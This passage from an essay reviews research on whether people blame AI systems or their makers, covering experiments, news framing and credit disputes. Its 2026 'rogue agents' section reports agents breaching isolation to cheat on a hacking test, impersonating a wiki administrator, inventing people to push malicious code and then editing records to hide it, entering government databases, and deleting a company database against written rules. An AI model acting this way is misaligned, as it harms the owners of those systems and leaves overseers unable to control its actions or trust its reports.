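Stuart and Kneer point out that people can blame a traffic jam for making them late without thinking that the traffic did anything wrong. "I blame the AI" may likewise mean only that the fault lay in the software. If so, high blame ratings would not show that people see the AI as a moral agent.

Stuart and Kneer tried to find out whether people mean it literally when they say a robot "knew" something. They showed participants four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. People speaking loosely about the robot should have preferred the quotation marks or the statement about information. Participants showed no such preference, and they treated the robot much like the human and the company.

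This evidence is weaker than it looks. The story had already stated that Jarvis knew, and participants could agree with all four statements, so anyone who accepted the story would have answered the same way. The answers about desire are more informative because the story did not mention what Jarvis wanted. Participants tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, to a similar extent for all three.

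Researchers have also asked people for their reasons. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Voiklis and colleagues in which participants justified blaming a robot by referring to its thoughts, intentions and ability to choose, just as they did for a human. However, when researchers let people decline to blame a machine, many do. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, only 60% to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. Shank and DeSanti asked about an AI beauty contest judge that picked mostly light-skinned winners. People readily called its decision wrong, but fewer than half said a moral violation had occurred.

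The Munich participants gave the most puzzling answers, agreeing strongly that the AI warning system was a tool but still holding it partly responsible. Longin and colleagues see a conflict between what people believe about AI and how they judge it. But ratings of the system's causal influence followed the same pattern as ratings of its responsibility, so some participants may have meant only that the warning helped cause the result. This would remove most of the conflict, though it does not explain why participants assigned no such responsibility to the device without AI.

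How people treat a real machine may reveal more than their answers about an imaginary one. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie misreported how many items students had found in a scavenger hunt, which cost them a $20 prize. Most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students said it was at least somewhat morally accountable, though less so than a human and more so than a vending machine.

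Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, got a different response in a laboratory in Eindhoven, where 106 people sat with a small robot that said it had let four miners die when it could have diverted a runaway train. Lee and colleagues conclude that the participants were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. One likely reason for the difference is that the students who dealt with Robovie had lost something themselves, while the miners were only characters in a story. The hotel's guest also lost something herself, so she may be angrier with the booking system than someone who reads about her in the news.

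It seems most likely that "I blame the AI" mixes both meanings, in proportions that vary from person to person.

### One system's misdeed and the reputation of the rest

People may also treat "AI" as a single character. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments about an office assistant. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software so that the damage will excuse its late work. In the other, it installs ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants rated how likely the assistant was to do various wrong things, such as breaking the law after an authority figure had told it not to. They then rated others of its kind.

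In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant. A misdeed by the assistant made them expect more wrongdoing from chatbot assistants in general (3.93 against 2.74 on a seven-point scale) and from human personal assistants in general (3.49 against 2.67).

In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. When Ezal was an AI, its misdeed raised the expected wrongdoing of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. When Ezal was human, the rating for all humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people know how much humans differ but see AIs as very similar.

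The "double standard" in the title refers to how much one case changes people's minds. Participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans, even after reading about the malicious AI.

Gray and Wegner describe moral typecasting as something that happens to an individual, who keeps the same moral role across situations. In Ezal's case, participants extended the role to AIs in general. They came to see AIs as more likely to do wrong and less deserving of moral concern (3.65 against 4.28). Both views are part of seeing someone as a villain, so the result amounts to typecasting a whole class. The fit is imperfect because expectations of good deeds from AIs also fell slightly, while typecasting puts heroes and villains in the same category, as moral agents. Participants may simply have formed a lower opinion of AI.

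Accountability could suffer if people treat a company's failure as a failure of technology in general. If readers learn that the hotel's system cancelled a guest's stay, they may lose trust in every hotel's booking software, including software that asks guests to confirm. Careful hotels would then share the damage, and the careless one might look like just another customer of an unreliable industry. Manoli and colleagues did not ask about companies, so this is a guess.

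Evidence is divided on whether misbehaviour makes a machine seem less capable, as research on dehumanisation would predict. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) reports three experiments in which people saw less mind in harmful robots than in benevolent ones. In a related experiment, *Seeing the mind of robots* (Kuster and Swiderska, 2020) found that good or bad intentions made no difference to how much mind people saw.

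### Would a suffering machine get less blame?

Typecasting predicts that people will blame an AI system less if they see it as a victim. This prediction gained some practical relevance in October 2026, in a dispute over how users may treat Anthropic's Claude models. *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the company had forbidden such behavior toward the models. Anthropic said the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", as quoted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). Ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research are exempt. The policy does not explicitly mention the models' welfare, according to *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

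Goa reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, publicly rejects the premise that AI could be conscious. If he is right, a user who torments Claude is not being cruel to anyone.

Suleyman's position does not protect a machine from blame, however. Dawtry and Callan's participants saw almost no feeling in the robots and blamed them anyway. A thing that plans but cannot suffer is close to a villain as typecasting theory describes one. To stop people from blaming the machine, he would also have to persuade them that it does not choose what it does.

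Few people seem ready to see AI as a victim. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, all 14 AI systems scored below an ant on moral patiency. Ladak and colleagues also cite a study in which Lima and colleagues asked people about 11 possible rights for AI. Most people weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support any of the others.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether sympathy for an AI system reduces blame for something it later does. Lee and colleagues came closest, by varying whether the robot in the story of the miners showed emotion. The emotional version looked down, lit its eyes blue and said that it felt guilty and ashamed. In an online study of 108 Americans, participants thought this robot more capable of feeling than the unemotional one (4.06 against 2.72 on a seven-point scale), but also credited it with more agency (5.08 against 3.95). Typecasting predicts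 a trade-off between the two.

The results for blame and punishment were inconsistent. In one exploratory analysis, Americans who saw more feeling in the robot blamed it more, the opposite of the prediction. In an online study of 106 Dutch people, perceived feeling was unrelated to blame. Its relation to punishment depended on how much agency people saw, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a tendency to punish a feeling robot less. In the laboratory, perceived feeling was related to neither blame nor punishment. The design is also not ideal for this purpose, because a robot that apologises for a death is a remorseful wrongdoer rather than a victim.

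The survey by Ladak and colleagues gives a further reason to doubt the prediction. AI systems that were rated higher in experience were also rated higher in moral agency, and this association was about as strong as the one between perceived agency and moral agency. One possible explanation is that people initially see so little mind in a machine that any sign of feeling makes it seem more like a person, and so more open to both blame and sympathy. The trade-off that typecasting describes might appear only once people take the machine's mind for granted, as they do with other people.

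A proper test would vary the suffering while keeping the wrongdoing the same. Some readers of the hotel story could learn that guests had spent weeks sending the booking system vicious abuse for fun, and others that it had spent those weeks handling routine requests. Both groups would read about the same cancelled trip and rate the system and the hotel separately.

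## Villain and hero labels in news reports and company statements

Most people learn about a misbehaving AI system from a news report or a company's statement, and critics tend to assume that the wording affects whom readers blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident. People may talk about the car's poor judgement, although responsibility lies with its developers, the company or the operators. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed it.

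Both claims are plausible, but the second premise of the blame-shifting argument needs evidence. Researchers have studied, usually in separate projects, how often journalists describe the AI system as the one acting and whether that wording changes what readers think.

Communication scholars call such choices framing. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, follows Robert Entman's definition, in which a writer frames something by selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable. She also describes a distinction between equivalence and emphasis frames. Equivalence frames present the same information in different ways, as the two sentences about the hotel's cancelled booking do. Emphasis frames give some parts of a story more attention, as a report would if it spent ten paragraphs on the hotel's software and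 one on the hotel.

Agentive language can describe a system as acting ("the system cancelled her stay") or, in its stronger form, as also having a mind ("the system thought she wasn't coming"). Critics often object to both forms at once, but news reports use them at very different rates.

### How often news reports make AI the doer

In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) analysed 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. Coverage nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015, peaked in 2018 and became more critical over time. The number of articles about governance rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. More than half of all the articles mentioned at least one of four risks, most often data bias and surveillance. These are largely harms that organisations do to people with software, so news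 coverage can criticise AI without presenting the machine as a villain.

Nguyen and Hekman warn that humanising AI makes it easier to deflect questions about accountability, but they did not measure how often journalists humanise it. Their software sorted the articles by vocabulary into 14 "frames", such as AI and healthcare or AI weapons. Graves-Sandriman objects that these are topics rather than frames. Her objection is fair when it comes to blame, because an article about healthcare could describe either the hospital or the software as acting.

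Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, came closer to the question by using software that labels the role each thing plays in a sentence. In "AI thinks she'll look like this at 60", for example, AI is labelled as the thinker. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and analysed the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. They describe a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average in their own collection rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold.

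The share of articles with language of danger or risk also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two coders read 400 of the sentences containing such language and judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of those from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. Part of this growth came from stories about fraud and abuse, in which a person uses AI to hurt someone. Vague or very general threats from AI also roughly doubled.

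By contrast, the share of sentences that humanised AI, by presenting it as thinking, feeling or speaking, fell from 3.22% to 2.33%. One reason is that in 2022, when image generators were new, websites often ran pictures of what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. After the launch, news reports presented AI less often as thinking and more often as speaking, in phrases such as "AI said". Because coverage grew so much, the number of humanising sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, and people who read the news in general became more likely to come across one.

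These percentages do not include plain statements that AI did something, such as "the AI deleted the files", because Ryazanov and colleagues counted only thinking, feeling and communicating as humanising. According to their appendix, the software labelled AI 2,709 times as an instrument that someone uses and 385 times as the agent of an intentional act. The launch of ChatGPT made no significant difference to how often AI had either role. These counts leave out some other roles in which AI does something, such as creator or helper, but they suggest that journalists in 2022 and 2023 usually wrote about AI as a tool.

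The two coders also often disagreed about what counts as humanising, giving the same answer for only 65% of the sentences from before the launch and 59.5% of those from after it. The coder with a background in computer science was more likely to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw human qualities. The same difference in training may explain some of the argument over whether the press humanises AI.

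The most relevant count comes from *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, which covers 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East between 2022 and 2024. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were the main subject of 1,631 articles. Of those 1,631, 45.5% presented the technology as something that acts, but only 8.8% also presented it as having a mind. The researchers found none that described a model as having feelings or experiences. The use of mental language varied between outlets but not between regions.

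Critics are right that writers often describe AI systems as agents, but they overestimate how often this wording also attributes a mind to the system. Attributing a mind to a system can also be a way to attack it, as when journalists call chatbots "bullshitters". Explicit correction is rare. Writers denied that a model could do something in only about 6% of the sentences with a model as the subject.

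Some recent work suggests that villains and heroes are the wrong thing to look for. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed, and a recurring suggestion that AI is inevitable even if nobody knows where it will lead. Magalhães argues that this serves the interests of big technology companies. If he is right, a company can benefit from a story that has no AI hero or villain, because nobody has to answer for something that seems inevitable.

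*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal hold responsible for creating and solving ethical problems with generative AI. The newspapers placed responsibility at the societal level more often than at the individual level. Blaming "society" for a harm may understate a particular company's responsibility, but this is a different problem from blaming the machine.

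Journalists often write "the chatbot did it", but none of these studies counted how often they do so without naming the company nearby, which leaves readers to guess whose chatbot it was. Researchers could get that number from the same collections of articles.

### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

Older evidence that grammar can affect blame comes from studies about people, not AI systems. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes an experiment in which Fausey and Boroditsky gave participants a story about Mrs Smith, who starts a fire while reaching for a napkin. In one version she topples a candle and ignites the tablecloth, and in the other the candle topples and the tablecloth ignites. Participants who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more and held her liable for more of the cost, although the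 second version also made it clear that she had knocked it over. Tonković and colleagues replicated the result in 2022.

People often use this experiment to argue against agentive language for AI, but it suggests a somewhat different mechanism from the one in the second premise. Mrs Smith got less blame because the sentence no longer made her the doer, not because anyone thought the candle was a moral agent. Similarly, "the booking system cancelled her stay" could reduce the blame on the hotel even if readers see the system as no more capable of wrongdoing than a candle. A reporter who wanted to avoid this would need to mention the hotel, not just stop describing the software in human terms.

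The 2025 experiment tested the idea on AI. In it, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give good advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error". In the other, the company had designed it to give good advice, and it generated a dangerous recommendation. Both versions end with the patients' families preparing to sue the company. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

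| Average responsibility | AI as the doer | AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On average, the wording made almost no difference, though participants rated the company slightly worse when the AI was the doer. Averages summarize these ratings poorly because many participants answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that relies on the order of the ratings and accounts for participants' experience with AI. In that model, participants with little experience held the AI more responsible when the wording made it the doer. Participants also held the company less responsible with this wording, especially if they had more experience with AI.

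The study's title overstates these results. If blame had moved from the company to the AI, the same people should have blamed the AI more and the company less. Instead, the wording affected ratings of the AI mainly among inexperienced participants and ratings of the company mainly among experienced ones. The results were only modestly significant, and with about 60 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of five points in either direction. The two stories also differed in more than grammar, since only one used words like "tried" and "knew".

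A much larger experiment found even less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions that described the systems in human terms, for example that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". The others got versions that referred to the mechanisms behind the models. For recommendation systems, these versions often described companies as acting, for example by using the systems to influence what people buy.

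Before and after reading, participants looked at short cases in which AI had done harm, such as a chatbot telling a customer the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on the ranking of any of the three parties. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect for developers and deployers but was inconclusive for the user and the AI system.

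This result could mean only that a single reading session cannot change anyone's mind, so Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles that warned about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. They also used more humanising language to describe a chatbot afterwards. But they ranked the responsibility of users and developers much as they had before. The content of an article seems to matter more than its wording, and even alarming content does not necessarily change whom people hold responsible.

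An important limitation here is that participants read about AI in general and then judged new cases that were worded the same for everyone. The study therefore tests whether humanising language has a lasting effect on how people think about AI, but not whether people blame the hotel less for a cancellation when the report says the booking system made it. Hou and colleagues also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading the news.

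Other studies have found larger effects. Petersen (2025), in *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, reports that agentive wording can make people hold AI more responsible for both good and bad outcomes. Petersen also reports that readers who already tend to humanise AI are most at risk of doing so without noticing. The Dr. A.I. experiment measured that tendency with a questionnaire and found that it did not help predict the ratings.

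Mello et al. asked 430 people to judge six things done by an AI home assistant, some good and some bad. Participants blamed the assistant more when it had human-like qualities. Those who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible (a strong correlation of −0.68). This correlation, the kind of result critics often have in mind, compares people with different opinions. It does not show that the human-like version made anyone blame the company less. The experiment also varied how human-like the product was, which is a bigger change than changing the verbs in a news report.

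Together, the experiments give the second premise only weak support. Wording probably has some effect on how responsible an AI system seems, at least for people who know little about AI and are reading about a specific incident, but there is little evidence that it reduces blame for the company. The premise would be stronger if it were about reports that leave the company out altogether, as the version without Mrs Smith's action did, but neither main experiment tested that. The Dr. A.I. story named the company in both versions.

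### The "rogue agents" of 2026

In 2026, the word "rogue" became prominent in news stories about AI agents that got into other people's computers. In the best-known case, which began in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated without payment from OpenAI. According to the summary of its findings in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills by working out the answers.

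Two further cases involved impersonation. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and pretended to be one of its administrators, using the administrator's username with one letter swapped for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to get the code approved. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

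In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also entered Australian and US government databases. One agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

Headlines for these stories often described the AI as wilful and also named the company. Fortune reported in October that "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents", and the Australian magazine Information Age wrote in November of "OpenAI's Medicare breach". Readers of either headline would know which company to be angry with. These few examples suggest that agentive language hides famous developers less than critics fear. A small firm that deploys another company's agent could be easier to miss.

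OpenAI's own statements were more ambiguous. Higgins quotes a post in which the company admitted that agents "sent training and evaluation data to third-party services when they shouldn't have". He thinks this puts the responsibility on the agents. But in the same sentence the company placed them in "our research environment", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "our agents' use of internet access". OpenAI therefore acknowledged that the agents were its own, but it did not say in these statements who gave them internet access or which safeguards it had decided to do without.

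PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a different kind of accident in April 2026, when a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted the company's live database. The agent broke written rules against such actions, but it used access already available to it and did not need to break in anywhere. Some reports described the agent as rogue and presented the explanation it wrote afterwards as a confession.

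The same thing had happened to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, news outlets ran headlines saying that Grok had "apologised" for producing sexualised images of children. The chatbot wrote the apology because a user asked for one. A chatbot will produce a remorseful or defiant statement depending on the request, so the text was not evidence that xAI accepted fault or planned to change anything.

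Reports that Grok apologised are a better example of harmful wording than most uses of "rogue", a word that at least suggests something still needs fixing. An apology is part of accountability because whoever apologises admits the wrong to the victims and says they intend to put it right. Readers who believe that Grok apologised may think this part of accountability is done.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

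People object to the word "rogue" for different reasons. In September 2026 the Associated Press advised journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", Columbia Journalism Review reports. It asked them to explain what a system does and how well, who built it and whom it could affect. The content studies suggest that the second part of this advice is more useful for accountability, because journalists rarely describe AI as having a mind but often describe it as the one acting. A reporter can follow the first part and still write "the agent deleted the database" without saying who built the agent.

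In the same column, Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, knowing from an earlier holiday that it was only a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had gone wild or escaped containment. The comparison makes the reports sound silly, but it also weakens her argument. The child did act without anyone's instructions, and adults have to plan for that. A parent could reasonably blame the hotel for its weak password and still want to know what the child had done.

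Techdirt says that calling software "rogue" humanises it in an unhelpful way, which is good for headlines but hides important issues. Yet its own account describes agents impersonating humans and collaborating, and it is very hard to describe the incidents without such verbs. Rejecting the word "rogue" is compatible with being very worried about the agents, and the article does not treat the events as harmless. Its headline reports that researchers want to slow AI development down.

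Higgins goes further and writes that AI cannot take independent actions at all. As evidence, he cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's systems had fairly mundane instructions to collect data and turned to hacking when they struggled to get it from websites. He thinks OpenAI could easily have forbidden hacking, and infers from its failure to do so that it wanted to see what the agents would do. That inference is weak, because companies fail to forbid many things they did not expect. In his own account, the agents also chose a method that their developer did not predict, which is most of what people on the other side of the dispute mean by "rogue".

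Defenders of the word, or of something close to it, point out that nobody seems to have ordered the conduct. Someone who hires a burglar is responsible for something different from someone whose employee turns to burglary, and a report should make clear which case it is describing. Some of the behaviour is also hard to explain as a simple lack of restrictions. An ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked computers that scans for weaknesses, does not rewrite the record of what it did when someone objects, though a comment Higgins quotes compares the agents to botnets.

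Developers' assessments give this side some support. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company judged the behaviour misaligned, roughly meaning that a system pursues aims or uses methods its developers did not intend. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But Anthropic also reported that the models' instructions described a simulation and that a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet, so both the behaviour and the mistake were part of the explanation.

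Calling an AI system "misaligned" rather than "rogue" makes the developer's responsibility easier to see. "Rogue" implies that the system turned against whoever was in charge, while "misaligned" implies a fault that may well come from the developer's training. However, "misaligned" is a technical term that many readers would not know, and a developer could use it as an excuse by presenting misalignment as a mysterious condition of the model that the company had no part in causing.

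PocketOS is a useful test of both positions because the agent broke a rule without breaking into anything. It already had written instructions, the easy solution Higgins proposes, and did what they prohibited anyway. This is close to his own definition of "rogue", which is independently deciding to do something prohibited. He might reply that software does not decide anything, but then the word could never apply to software, and his argument about missing restrictions would be irrelevant.

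The critics have a stronger case on access. The agent could delete the live database only because the people and companies around it had left it able to. Higgins quotes an engineer, Ramy Rahman, who says that firms need to improve at "extending the right amount of privilege to the AI". Withholding a permission prevents an action even if the agent ignores its written rules. If a report calls the agent rogue without explaining this, readers may conclude that it overcame some barrier, when its access already let it delete the database.

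The Hugging Face attack was close to the opposite. The agents got past barriers that should have kept them apart, but it is less clear that anyone had told them not to hack. Calling both cases "rogue" obscures whether a system ignored its instructions or got around its restrictions. The first failure requires better training or less trust in written rules, and the second requires stronger containment.

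The word "rogue" seems accurate in a limited sense, because the agents did things nobody had asked for and in some cases broke explicit rules. But it is misleading when used to explain the incident. A reporter could instead write that an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database against its written rules, using access that nobody had restricted. Readers would then know what the agent did and have a reason to ask about the people who set it up.

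### Heroes and the people who lose credit

Praise raises the same questions about wording, and sometimes disputes over who made a discovery. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

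Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. Whoever is right, the announcement made it harder to see what people had contributed. Readers who are told that Claude made the discovery have less reason to ask who chose the databases, decided what to look for and recognised that the result was interesting. The scientists in Copenhagen also had to compete with Claude for recognition.

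In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for about $432,000. Epstein and colleagues started from this sale in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), a study of how people divide credit for such work. People who saw the AI as more human-like held it more responsible for the artwork and divided the credit differently among the humans involved. When the researchers varied whether they described the AI as a tool or an agent, this also changed how people saw the AI and divided the credit.

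Wording had a clearer effect here than it had on blame in Hou and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that participants here were judging a particular artwork, and few people have a settled view of who deserves the credit when an artist uses someone else's software. People may be more certain that a company should answer for a harmful product. Longin and colleagues also found that a car warning system got far more credit than blame, which suggests that people are more willing to share praise with a machine than blame.

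A company has little reason to fear losing credit in this way. Anthropic presumably expected the praise for Claude's discovery to reflect well on Anthropic, and the people who could lose credit were scientists inside and outside the company. But when a system is cast as a villain, its maker gains if people see the two as separate. Companies therefore have a motive to write "our model" when the news is good and "the agent" when it is bad. OpenAI's statements about its agents did not follow this pattern consistently, and nobody seems to have counted how often company statements in general do.

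## Scapegoating: does blaming the AI reduce blame for the company?

The third premise of the blame-shifting argument is that readers think better of a company if it writes "the agent" when it reports bad news, because they put some of the blame on the AI. The company gains from this wording only if the premise is true.

Scapegoating means blaming one party in a way that reduces the blame on another who deserves it. Suppose the hotel's manager tells the guest that the AI misread her message. She may become angry with the AI while staying just as angry with the hotel. She may also accept this explanation, which is true, and ask why the hotel let software cancel bookings unchecked. The manager has scapegoated the AI only if the explanation leads the guest to blame the hotel less than it deserves.

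Suppose instead that the hotel had tested the system carefully and the developer had hidden a known fault. The guest ought to blame the hotel less once she learns this. So a fall in blame for a company does not prove scapegoating, because it may be a fair response to the facts.

### Why the rating scale matters

Some researchers ask participants to divide 100% of the blame between the parties, and others ask for a separate rating of each party. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. In this invented example, three groups of readers each see a different version of the hotel story and rate each party's fault from 0 to 10. The last two columns convert the ratings into shares.

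| Version of the story | Hotel's fault | System's fault | Hotel's share | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary booking software | 8 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| A system that makes its own decisions | 8 | 4 | 67% | 33% |
| A system with a name and a personality | 9 | 6 | 60% | 40% |

Readers of the second version blame the hotel exactly as much as readers of the first, but its share of the blame is 13 points lower. Readers of the third version blame the hotel the most, yet its share is the lowest. A researcher who measured only the shares would wrongly conclude that the hotel had shifted blame to a scapegoat.

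Separate ratings can miss a real fall in blame, because a furious reader and a very angry one may both give the hotel the maximum score. Asking readers to divide a fixed total of blame also makes sense when there is a fixed sum of money to divide. If the guest has lost €600, every euro the developer pays her is one the hotel does not have to pay. But a booking system cannot pay anything, so the share of blame it gets in a survey does not correspond to any part of the €600.

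### Does a more human-like AI take blame off the company?

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) reports the experiments that address scapegoating most directly. The experiments used both kinds of scale. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In Study 1, 180 people each read three of five stories modelled on real incidents. In one, a photo service's AI called Mia labels a user's African American friends as gorillas. In the others, an AI shows violent videos to children, discriminates against disabled people, favours high-status people when handing out Covid-19 vaccines, or censors important news. Participants rated the AI's mind on five questions, such as whether it could make intentional decisions or feel emotions. They then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties.

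On average, people assigned 7.8% of the blame to the AI, 40.5% to the programmer, 34.8% to the company and 16.9% to the government. Those who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share (correlations of 0.36 for agency and 0.39 for experience) and gave the company a smaller one (−0.19 and −0.23). In Joo's statistical model, each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale was associated with 3.8 more percentage points of blame for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company.

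Because the total blame was fixed, more blame for the AI had to mean less for someone else. That doesn't explain why the company's share fell, when perceived mind made no significant difference to the programmer's share or the government's. Joo suggests that because companies are complex and opaque, their part in a failure is easier to discount than the programmer's. Study 1 is also only correlational.

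Joo therefore varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have in two experiments. In Study 2, 163 participants read about the vaccines, the censored news or both. For half of them, the AI had a human-like profile. The vaccine system, for example, was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7.

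Study 3 went back to shares of 100%. Its 101 participants read about a three-year-old girl who repeatedly watches a gory cartoon clip that an AI has shown her. The human-like version of the AI was Tony, a fun-loving guitarist who is aware of his situation and makes intentional decisions. This story also explained that a company called Videy planned and funded the AI, a programmer called Hana developed it, and Videy's AI management team had a say in the final decisions about which videos were safe.

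| Party | Study 2, plain AI (1–7) | Study 2, human-like AI (1–7) | Study 3, plain AI | Study 3, human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| The programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| The company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| The company's AI team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| The government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

The human-like profile increased blame for the AI in both experiments. In Study 2, the company's blame rating was 0.4 points higher with the human-like AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Study 3, the company's share of the blame fell by about six points. This resembles the invented hotel example, where the company's share falls even though no one thinks better of it.

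The evidence that the company's blame fell in Study 3 is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. The results for the AI and the company were barely significant (p = 0.04 and 0.045), and neither would have been significant in an ordinary two-tailed test. If blame did move, some of it seems to have moved to a person, since the AI gained only 4.4 of the 6.3 points that the company lost and most of the rest went to Hana.

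In all three studies, participants blamed the company far more than the AI. Joo describes the findings as an early sign that scapegoating is possible and advises caution because they depend so much on how one measures blame, which seems right. Another reason for caution is that the profile of Tay and his dog probably didn't convince most participants that the AI had a mind, since it raised the AI's average mind rating only from 2.31 to 3.03 out of 7.

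### Better robots and careless companies

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used separate ratings and did find some sign of a shift. They returned to Jarvis, the farming company's robot with the risky fertiliser, and gave each of 347 people one of three versions. The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A more capable one has those concepts too, and can hold a conversation and work out what people are thinking. The most advanced also has something like emotions, having learned "distress" from a low battery or an overheating motor. Every version is described as knowing there is a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater and going ahead anyway.

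Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and the emotions made no further difference. But they thought the company was more reckless, and its decision to use Jarvis more wrong, when the robot was the simplest one. They also tended to blame the company more in that case, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Kneer and Stuart conclude that people partly excuse a company for harm done by a sophisticated system.

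Participants may have blamed the company less when the robot was more capable because using it was then a better decision, not because they shifted blame to the robot. They were asked how much blame the company deserved "for having Jarvis manage the fields", which is a worse decision if Jarvis has no idea what human health is. A fairer test would keep the robot's abilities the same and change only how human the company makes it sound.

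### When a machine fails instead of a person

Other researchers have compared machines with people doing the same job, which is close to the comparison that the third premise needs.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with real money. At a German university in 2019, 149 participants each solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether a stranger's bonus would depend on their own answers or on a delegate's. For some, the delegate was another participant; for the rest, it was an algorithm that made about as many mistakes as the participants did. The stranger could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, but had to set an amount for each possible choice and outcome before learning which had occurred.

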